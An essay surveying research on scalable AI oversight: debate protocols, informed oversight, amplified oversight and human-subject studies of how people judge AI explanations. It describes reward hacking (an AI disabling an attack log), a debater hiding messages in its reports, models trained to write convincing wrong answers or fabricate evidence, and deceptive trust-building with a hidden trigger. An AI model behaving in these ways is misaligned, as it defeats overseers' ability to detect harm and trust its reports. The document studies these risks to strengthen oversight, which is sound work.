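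*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support her claim, and that a majority is enough. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 do not, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she had said that 50 papers support it, one bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob could object that her argument is too sensitive.

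A debate with three levels of this kind would have 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so 300 separate debates would expose a lie more than 99 per cent of the time. The guarantee now holds for each question, not just on average, and an honest debater's best strategy no longer depends on what the opponent does.

But a judge who has checked 300 of these claims may understand very little about the subject. In a stable argument, few pieces matter much on their own, so seeing one explains little about the conclusion. The judge can say how many papers would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail without being able to explain why the others agree.

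The theory doesn't require the judge to understand more than this. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol using judgement only in this way can do substantially better than theirs. To extend debate to more problems, researchers would have to assume something about how people reach their judgements.

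### A correct verdict and a slanted picture

The judge may get a misleading picture of the evidence even if the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame poor maintenance can pick evidence that both proves the bridge unsafe and hints at neglect.

Suppose the real cause is a design that traps water in the joints. The debater shows genuine photographs of rust and records of missed inspections, but never mentions the drawings. The judge is right to close the bridge. But if someone asks what would have kept it safe, the judge will say more inspections, and the city may build its next bridge to the same design.

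Barnes and Christiano had encountered a related problem, in which a debater made only true claims that together were misleading. They addressed it by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. That doesn't help here, because the photographs do support the answer, and nobody is debating the cause of the damage.

Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can hide a message in the 2023 form of debate. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and the other can challenge any report that is far enough off. The first debater can encode the message by shifting each report slightly up or down. In the simplest case their theorem covers, shifts smaller than 1 in 2,400 hardly change the debater's chance of winning, but over enough steps the record can reveal a substantial part of the message. Their proposed partial remedy lets the opponent challenge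 a steady drift over a window of many steps. To catch shifts half as large, the window has to be four times as long.

No people took part in this work, and the theorem measures only how much information the record contains about the hidden message. The message need not be false, and the judge may not notice it. It would take an experiment to find out whether a debater could change how human judges read the evidence while still letting them reach the right verdict.

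### Experiments with human judges

Researchers have often tested debate on reading comprehension, because they know the right answers and can keep the text from the judge. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters argue over multiple-choice questions about short stories. The judges hadn't read the stories and saw only the arguments and short quotations. They chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question and the possible answers.

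An earlier experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from debate on the same set of stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael and colleagues gave for the difference. Their judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. They also couldn't read the story at all, whereas the judges in the earlier experiment could read it for a limited time. So the benefit may depend on how much less the judge knows than the debaters, and on whether the judge can ask about what is still unclear.

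In a newer experiment, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested judges who already had strong views about COVID-19. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a factual claim were about 10 per cent more accurate overall than those who heard from one adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

These studies scored the judges' final answers and, in some cases, how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Neither measure shows whether the judges understood the stories or the science. A judge may pick the right reason for a character leaving home only because the debater arguing for a different reason couldn't find a quotation to support it. To test for understanding, researchers could change one event in the story and ask the judge, without help from the debaters, whether the character would still have left. They could then compare the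 judge's answers with those of people who had read the whole story.

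## Whether the overseer must know the system's reasons

In the debate experiments, researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes. An overseer who scores a model's work on new problems has no answer key, and training pushes the model towards whatever the overseer scores highly. Christiano thought this made gaps in the overseer's knowledge dangerous. He called the remedy informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything the AI system knew when it chose its output.

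### What a gap in knowledge can hide

One of Christiano's examples is an AI that has to produce original art. A copied painting looks original to anyone who has never seen the source, so the overseer can't judge whether a painting is original without knowing how the AI made it.

Fiction raises the same problem. Suppose an overseer scores stories from 0 to 10. The model can write a new story and earn a 6, or lightly rewrite a forgotten one and earn a 9. The overseer would give the copy a 0 if they recognised it, but they can't compare every story with every book ever printed. Each copy the overseer misses trains the model to copy more.

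Sometimes the overseer can recover the missing information. If the model looked up pictures in an external memory while it worked, a log can show which ones. If it memorised them during training, the information is somewhere in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and researchers would need new techniques to extract it.

In Christiano's other example, which has higher stakes, someone wants an AI to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. Suppose there are ten attacks a month, and a log records every one that succeeds. The AI could block eight of them, leaving two in the log. But it would earn more reward by disabling the log, because the overseer would see no attacks even if all ten succeeded.

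Watching everything the AI does may not help, because the overseer could have a record of every bit the AI sent and still not recognise a command that stopped the logging. Christiano concluded that even a small gap in the overseer's understanding can leave a harmful action as well hidden as if the overseer had seen nothing.

In this case the overseer lacks only one fact, and doesn't need to know how the AI found the command or how the rest of the network works. One commenter worried that overseers would have to reverse-engineer a whole model, which would be far too slow. Christiano replied that overseers need to know the facts the model "knows", which is less than fully understanding what it does. His example was linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data. Running it is much easier than designing a good formula by hand, but he thought the fitted formula probably doesn't "know"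 anything its user doesn't.

A fact may be useless to an overseer who can't connect it with anything else. "This command stops process 4112" is a warning only to someone who knows that process 4112 writes the log. So informed oversight requires the overseer to grasp at least the connections that make an action good or bad, and philosophers associate this kind of grasp with understanding.

### Dai's objections

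Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't just give a low score to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. The AI could also supply an explanation for the overseer to use as a hint. The model would then be no better than its overseer, but later rounds of amplification could improve both.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer with this rule could never use them. Amplification might not make the reasons clear until the model was much more capable. By then the model could find more sophisticated actions, whose reasons were even harder to discover.

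Dai hadn't meant that the overseer must be able to state the reason for an action. If the action had good results, the explanation could be that it works, which the overseer can see for themselves. Christiano answered that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original problem, because the AI may know that the result only looks good, as with an empty log. He also found it unclear what it would mean to accept only actions that people understand, since any action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

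Dai then suggested that the overseer could instead imagine having thought of the action themselves, and score it by how much they would approve of it. They would sometimes approve an action with bad consequences they hadn't foreseen, but they would make the same mistake if deciding alone.

Christiano disagreed. He said that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or used a very powerful search. An overseer can imagine having thought of a command without gaining any of the knowledge that would have led them to it.

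People often act without understanding why an action should work. Christiano said that an overseer sometimes expects an action to go well because similar actions have gone well before, and that this reasoning is too important to leave out. Dai pointed out that it can mislead people even when no AI is involved. For example, someone with an imperfect attack detector might try various ways of protecting a network, find one that happens to fool the detector, and use it everywhere because it seems to work.

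Dai seems right that people run the same kind of risk, but the risk is much greater for a model that searches widely. Suppose one possible fix in a million looks excellent because it fools the detector. Someone who tries 100 fixes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across one. A model that searches through ten million will find about ten on average, and it will choose one of them if they look better than the genuine fixes. Christiano thought powerful searches were dangerous for this reason even when people run them.

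A model could mislead the overseer without aiming to deceive anyone. Another participant described an AI that searches for plans that both serve a harmful aim and look good to the overseer. Dai thought further training should weaken the harmful aim, since a model that gave more weight to looking good would score higher. The participant replied that training doesn't always find the highest-scoring model. Dai also thought that a model trained hard enough to look good would reliably find flaws in the overseer's judgement, so removing the harmful aim would not make it safe.

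Dai also wondered whether the model's advantage was a kind of memory. Training stores lessons from a huge number of examples in the model, while the overseer judges each case from scratch. Perhaps the overseer could consult the training data too. Christiano thought this was a reason to believe informed oversight might be possible, but not a guarantee that people would learn everything from the data that the model had.

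### Safety or competitiveness

If developers reward only actions whose reasons they know, they give up useful actions, and a less careful developer can build a more capable system. But if they also reward actions that merely seem to work, they may train the model to do things that only look good.

Suppose a model proposes 100 changes to a network, and the overseer can follow the reasons for 60. Of the other 40, 39 would each save a day's work and one would let attackers in. If the overseer refuses all 40, the 39 days of savings are lost. Accepting them all is better only if a break-in would do less harm than losing those 39 days.

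In reality, the overseer doesn't know how many of the 40 are bad, and can't estimate that number from the 60 they understood. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do safety research, explains why. Optimisation pressure concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may also look unlike human ones. AI systems often share weights, data and training methods, so a second system may repeat the first one's mistake, which makes its agreement weaker evidence than a second person's.

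Developers could avoid part of the dilemma by training the model to imitate an amplified human rather than to maximise the human's ratings. Christiano agreed that they would then no longer need informed oversight to give the model the right incentives. They would still need it to make sure the model behaves well in all circumstances. He also didn't see how imitation could compete with training by reward, unless reward turned out to add nothing.

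He hoped to escape the dilemma by giving the overseer more knowledge than the model. Such an overseer would be expensive, but it wouldn't have to score all of the model's actions. If it costs ten times as much per action as the model, developers can keep its total cost below the model's by having it score fewer than one in ten actions.

### A verdict as good as an informed one

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats informed oversight as an ideal. If people knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always correctly endorsed those outputs, they could rule out misalignment, which the paper defines as the AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The paper's less ambitious aim is amplified oversight, which applies to one output at a time and requires feedback as good as if the human "understood all of the reasons that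 the AI system produced that output".

This standard compares the actual overseer's verdict with that of an imaginary overseer who understands everything relevant. If the actual verdict is as good, the system has met the standard, however little the actual overseer understands. Similarly, a hospital might want a blood test to be as accurate as a specialist's examination. The nurse who reads the result doesn't need the specialist's understanding and doesn't gain it by reading the number.

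The paper's example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. A second AI looks for flaws and points to a few lines, and a person judges whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. If they do, the person rejects the contract, as a lawyer who understood the whole document would. But the lawyer could also say how to fix the contract and what else the fix would affect.

The DeepMind authors don't present this as a shortcoming. They want protocols that give people good reason to believe their oversight will extend to situations they "cannot directly understand". They contrast such protocols with having an AI write an understandable explanation of each output, which could be convincing but in bad faith. On this approach, people need to understand why the protocol works more than why a particular answer is right.

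Developers can also make overseers' verdicts more accurate without adding to anyone's understanding. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people and AI models that checked the facts in AI outputs. Combining the two sets of ratings according to how confident the AI was gave better results than using either set alone.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) is more critical of oversight that only asks a person to approve or reject, which someone who understands nothing about the output can do. It objects to approving an output "whose grounds nobody could retrieve if they tried", but not to short verdicts as such, since a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the approver has read the recorded reasons. An overseer who followed DeepMind's approach could keep an output's grounds retrievable by recording the flaws the second AI raised and the replies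 to them, provided the AI's reasons can be recorded at all.

It is hard to check whether a verdict is as good as an informed one if nobody has the informed verdict. Researchers can test a protocol on questions that experts already understand, but the DeepMind paper describes weaknesses in the usual ways of doing so. Hiding a text from human judges gives the debaters an advantage only in information, while future AI systems may also reason and persuade better than people. Using a weak AI model as the judge imitates more of that gap, but the model may follow arguments too poorly to give useful feedback. Developers will have to rely on such tests when they apply the protocol to questions that no one understands.

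### Reasons that no one can put into words

The DeepMind authors concede that some of an AI system's reasons may be "non-verbalisable". These might be statistical correlations in a large dataset, or concepts that a system can learn from experience but that have no short description in ordinary language. The authors credit AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. They want oversight to take such reasons into account even if nobody can make them explicit, but they note that most of the methods rely on explanations or arguments.

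Suppose a model warns that a section of transit track is about to crack, based on 5,000 vibration readings, none of which matters much by itself. The overseer could see the weight the model gives each reading and still not know what is wrong with the track. But if 180 of the last 200 warnings were correct, the overseer has a good reason to send a repair crew.

Christiano accepted that an overseer can trust a method because it has worked before. His example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without proofs. Someone who has checked many of Ramanujan's intuitions against later proofs can rely on the next one. In Christiano's view, an informed overseer has to do more only if the same intuitions also imply other facts that nobody can check this way.

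A good record can't rule out every danger. Let T be the hypothesis that a source tells the truth in general, and let S be the hypothesis that it tells the truth only in cases the overseer can check. Both predict a perfect record in the cases that the overseer has checked, so by Bayes' rule

P(T | record) / P(S | record) = P(T) / P(S)

If T seemed 99 times as likely as S at first, it will still seem 99 times as likely after 1,000 correct answers. Christiano thought S would probably not be catastrophic if the source only happened to be wrong where nobody looked. He worried about a source that tells the truth to earn the overseer's trust and plans to exploit that trust later. The overseer needs to know about that plan, but it doesn't appear in any of the answers.

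The track model probably has no plans, so the overseer can reasonably accept not knowing its reasons. With a more general system, the overseer would find it harder to distinguish reasons the system can't put into words from reasons it is hiding.

### Knowing whatever the model knows

Perhaps a human with many assistants can learn everything a model has learned, even if a human alone can't. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define a property of such a team that would solve the informed oversight problem. A question-answering system is ascription universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation, given enough resources for the comparison. An amplified system with this property would have all the information that the model it oversees has.

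Comparing the amplified system with the model requires a way to say what each believes. Christiano finds out what the amplified system believes by asking it. The model may not answer honestly, so he credits it with any beliefs that a reasonable method would find in it. For example, a chess program's moves may show that it values a pawn at three tempi, or three moves' worth of time. A program that outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, can count as knowing that it is prime. A method isn't reasonable if it does the hard work itself, for example by crediting a program that says yes to every question with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

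A definition of "better informed" has to allow for being less accurate about some things. Someone who sees dark clouds has learned something about the weather, but will make a worse forecast than before if the day stays dry. Christiano considered comparing what the two systems know, but wrote that he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", so he based his definition on trust instead.

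Let E be our own expectations and E_A those of the amplified system A. Let I be any suitable information about what A and the model believe. A is better informed than the model, from our point of view, if for every bounded quantity X

E[X | I] = E[E_A[X] | I]

This means our best estimate of X is what we expect A's estimate to be, whatever we learn about their beliefs. Suppose A puts the chance of a break-in at 30 per cent, while the model's behaviour implies 90 per cent. If we learn both numbers, our estimate should be 30 per cent. That makes sense only if we think A has already taken into account whatever led the model to 90.

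Christiano uses this to argue that a universal overseer solves the informed oversight problem. Suppose A rewards each action a according to how good it expects the action to be:

r(a) = E_A[U(a)]

Here U(a) is how good the action really is. If the model chooses one action over another because the reward is higher, A expects that action to be better, and since we trust A's expectations, we should too. In the network example, A would know that the command disables the log, because the model has that information, and would give the command a low reward. We are assuming that the model always picks the action with the higher reward, which it may not do in situations unlike its training.

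No one yet knows whether any real system could be universal. In one of Christiano's easier cases, a model has learned rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying" and draws conclusions from them. An amplified system with the same data could check how well the rules predict that data, accept them, and follow the model's deductions.

A harder case is a model that simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. The simulation might determine whether Alice is angry, although nothing in it is labeled "angry". The amplified system would have to find a translation from atom positions to moods, perhaps by searching for one that explains other things people know about Alice. Christiano didn't think any of the practical systems he proposed would be universal without a further mechanism.

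Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, considered a case in which training turns a deceptive system into a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table does no reasoning, so an overseer who inspects only its workings may find no deceptive beliefs in it. Hubinger concluded that the overseer must also know what happened during training. Even an overseer who knows everything a model knows today may not foresee what it will do later. If a model has learned to behave well until someone factors RSA-2048, it may not yet "know" that it will then behave badly.

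### Who holds the knowledge

In Christiano's definition, the overseer that knows what the model knows is the whole amplified system, including the assistants. The human in it may know very little of this. Suppose the model writes a story copied from a forgotten one, and one of 10,000 assistants has read the original. If the human asks whether the model's story is original, the system answers that it isn't and names the source. In Christiano's sense, the system already believed this before the human asked, since it would have given that answer to anyone, even though the human had no belief about it until then.

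When the human asks and is told that the story is a copy, they know this by testimony. If they compare it with the original, they can also understand which parts the model took and what it changed. But if the system sets the rewards itself, it can give the copy a 0 without ever telling the human, and training works equally well.

The definition requires the human to trust the system's answers but not to understand anything, and it doesn't guarantee that the trust is deserved. Rohin Shah, later first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that a system could meet the definition by persuading people with invalid arguments. Whether a system is universal also depends on who is judging. Google's engineers might believe that an AI serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

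Christiano accepted this limitation. He thought that people work on AI safety because they have reason to expect something bad, so a technique that removes that reason has dealt with the problem that motivated the work, though bad things might still happen. This is less reassuring if people stopped expecting trouble because the system persuaded them to. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that oversight methods like these "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". The assistants' knowledge protects people only if someone has good grounds to trust the system that combines it.

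Showing people only a few words at a time, to protect them from harmful messages, can make the system less knowledgeable. It loses any knowledge that people can use only when they see a whole task, such as the translator's knowledge of French. Christiano pointed out that someone with that knowledge would then no longer consider the system universal.

An overseer who has to make a decision, not just score answers, also needs to get the relevant facts from the system. If they ask whether the log shows any attacks, "no" can be a true answer even if the log had stopped running, so they would have to ask about that too. A broader question, such as "Do you know anything that would make me reject this?", doesn't require them to foresee the problem. But the system then has to predict what the overseer would object to, including things the overseer has never considered.

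## What people learn from AI explanations

If the system tells the overseer all the relevant facts and explains them well, researchers can measure the effect in at least three ways. They can count how often the overseer is right with the explanation available, take the AI away and test what the overseer can still do, or ask the overseer how well they understand.

The three measures may give different results. An engineer who reads that electrons would lose too much energy in a small ring may correctly reject the small ring while the explanation is on her screen. A week later, she may feel that she understands the matter but be unable to say whether the same objection applies to muons. A test without the AI comes closest to the four questions about understanding, but most experiments on oversight measure people's accuracy while they have the AI's help.

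### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn new ideas from an AI system comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

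For each position, AlphaZero's neural network computes a long list of numbers. Let z⁺ₜ be this list after t moves of the line that AlphaZero prefers, and z⁻ₜ the list after t moves of a worse line. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. Such a v represents something that the better line has at least as much of throughout. It might be a familiar idea, such as active pieces, or one that no player has named.

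To find out which of these concepts could be taught, the researchers used a weaker version of AlphaZero, from earlier in its training, as a student. They trained it on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on other positions. Selecting for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then dropped about a quarter of the rest because human games captured them too well to count as new.

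Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

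Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two.

In one of the positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king, so White can later give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. A player who understands the plan knows that White would be lost without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the first four positions, but solved two of four new ones after studying examples of this concept.

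The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for ideas that aren't obvious. The study also counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, whatever the player's reason. The players' comments suggest they often had good reasons. One explained that a quiet queen move kept out an enemy knight and protected a pawn. But the researchers themselves found it hard to say exactly what the positions illustrating a concept had in common.

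These players are in the top 0.004 per cent of those with an international ranking, so few people could be better prepared to learn from examples without commentary. Most overseers will know much less about the subject and will need the reasons explained.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in a way that less capable readers can check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

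To keep solutions readable, the researchers had the model write for a much smaller checker, often about a thousandth of its size. They rewarded the model for correct solutions that the checker rated convincing when it played a "helpful" role, and for convincing wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. They then trained a new checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Ideally, the checker would accept every helpful solution, and no model of the same kind could get it to accept a wrong one.

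The sneaky solutions became quite subtle. In one, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each flatmate pays $100. The only error is in the division, which should give 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. Over nearly 16,000 judgements, people judged helpful solutions from later training rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and much more often correct. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. In a pilot with ten people, later sneaky solutions were also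 harder to catch, but participants saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the tax by using two models. One learns to solve problems as accurately as it can, and a "translator" learns to rewrite those solutions in a form a weaker system can check. An overseer could learn mathematics from the translated solution but might learn little about how the first model found the answer.

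Kirchner's experiment measured only accuracy with the solution on the screen. The model was instructed to maximise the user's understanding, but nobody tested what users understood. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an explanation of how the model reasoned, and they consider correctness more important than understanding when stakes are high. Someone who catches the bad division can say what is wrong and give the right answer, but most adults could already do that calculation, so catching the error doesn't show that they learned anything from the model.

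### Arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a second model to predict their ratings. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, and ten computing students to judge programs. Each participant judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

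The training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the experiment and from 47 to 70 per cent in another. People's overall error rate in judging programs rose from 31 to 46 per cent. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for their answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

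In the version where acceptance of wrong answers reached 65 per cent, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of all the answers, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between the two options. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. A typical passage ran to about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

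Others have since found serious faults in the training. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the code cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that scored its arguments never saw the passage. Neither model could reliably favour the truth, so the training could only teach the first one to sound convincing.

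The critics reran the training for one of the two passage experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and higher scores no longer came with lower accuracy. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

This makes the study weak evidence that ordinary training on approval produces misleading models. The critics accept that this could happen but think the reported effects are probably much too large. Their objections concern how the models came to write misleading arguments. People in the study still accepted those arguments, which shows how badly people can judge a confident argument when they have no time to check it against the source.

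### Researching an answer after seeing it

More time may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or the invented language Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. But the AI's first answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them all. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but made no significant difference overall.

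Some people did catch the AI's mistakes by questioning it. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which the AI's first answer was wrong but the person afterward gave the right one. In 40 of them, the person got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the AI switched to the right answer and argued for it.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or 16 hours in all. Before the research, they saw GPT-4's answer and argument. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its work.

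The group with the list was right 73 per cent of the time and the group without it 74 per cent. Ten other people, who did their own research without seeing the AI's answer, were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of these ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but another two did very badly. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time, so on average the people who did their own research were no more accurate than if they had accepted its answers.

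After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had learned something, but not enough. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This would be an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

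One of the Lojban questions shows how this can go wrong. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in only one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. The AI said that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its list of things to check included whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Confirming this shows that the AI was right about those words, but it gives no reason to prefer either option, because both begin with them. To see that, a person needs to know which of the AI's claims its answer depends on.

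Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. This is a sensible strategy, but it works less well as models become able to answer everything their overseers can. People can also use it without understanding any of the AI's reasons.

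### The feeling of having understood

A person can be confident in an answer without feeling that they understand it. The manager of the accelerator project, for example, could be sure that the design will work and still admit to not knowing why. The best-known experiments on how well people judge their own understanding were done before these AI systems existed.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a helicopter. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these work and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain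 the devices. After reading an expert's account, they rated their new understanding higher again.

The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People usually know whether they can name a capital city or retell the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people may mistake what they could work out by looking at a device's parts for what they already know. An AI's explanation could have a similar effect on an overseer, who can answer questions by glancing at the screen and may not notice how little they could say without it. The 2002 studies didn't test this, but they suggest an easy precaution: having overseers write out their own explanation before they rate how well they understand.

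*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may defer to AI systems more readily when they can see a chain of reasoning. Many models write intermediate steps before their final answer, and products often show users these steps, or a summary of them, under labels such as "analysing". The steps read like a person thinking aloud, but they don't always match the process that produced the answer.

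Lack and colleagues think this display alone doesn't make people defer. It leads people to see the system as something that reasons, and they defer if they also think it reasons better than they do. The paper bases this argument on other people's findings, not on its own experiment. It cites research in which people trusted an AI more because an explanation was present, even though its content was random. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

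That seems too strong. A displayed chain of reasoning may misrepresent how a model reached its answer and still explain correctly why electrons lose so much energy in a tight ring. Withholding all reasons would keep overseers from being misled by bad ones, but they would also learn nothing from the good ones. Lack and colleagues' worry applies most clearly to overseers who treat the presence of steps as a sign of quality and don't check any of them.

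People may have some idea of what they could do without AI help. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes an unfinished experiment with programming students. Students who used ChatGPT felt more confident and found the tasks less complex, but they were less confident that they could use the same skills later without it. If that result holds up, asking overseers "Could you do this without the system?" may get a more accurate answer than asking whether they understand.

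### Skills after working with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested what people could do after they lost access to AI. They randomly divided 52 software developers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. One group could ask an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

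The group that had used AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent more than 30 per cent of their time writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz tested reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code because small syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a search or an AI query. They chose the other skills partly because people need them to supervise AI-written code. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the gap was widest on finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

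How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers used screen recordings to identify six ways of working with it. Average quiz scores were 65 per cent or higher for the three in which people stayed mentally involved, and below 40 per cent for the other three. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says that those who learned more asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. Those who left all the coding to the AI finished somewhat faster but learned little about the library.

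But the developers chose these ways of working themselves, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Each group was also small. The experiment shows that access to an assistant reduced what people learned on average, but not that telling everyone to ask for explanations would reverse that effect.

Other research has found that AI can help people learn. In two experiments in *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people practised writing with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool improved more, with less effort. In the second experiment, they did no better than people who only saw an AI-written cover letter and couldn't edit it, so the benefit seems to come from seeing a good example.

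The grandmasters also learned from good examples. Their task was to study the examples, whereas Shen and Tamkin's developers were told to finish as fast as they could. Readers can also see much of what makes a cover letter good, but they may learn little from a working program about why it works. Many overseers will be like the developers, with work to finish and an answer whose reasons are hard to see.

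The effects of long-term use are harder to measure. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI use, so Yao compared users' records with the entry lists of two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI use caused the difference in skill. But Yao's starting point, that two people can hand in the same AI-assisted work and have learned very different amounts from it, also applies to overseers.

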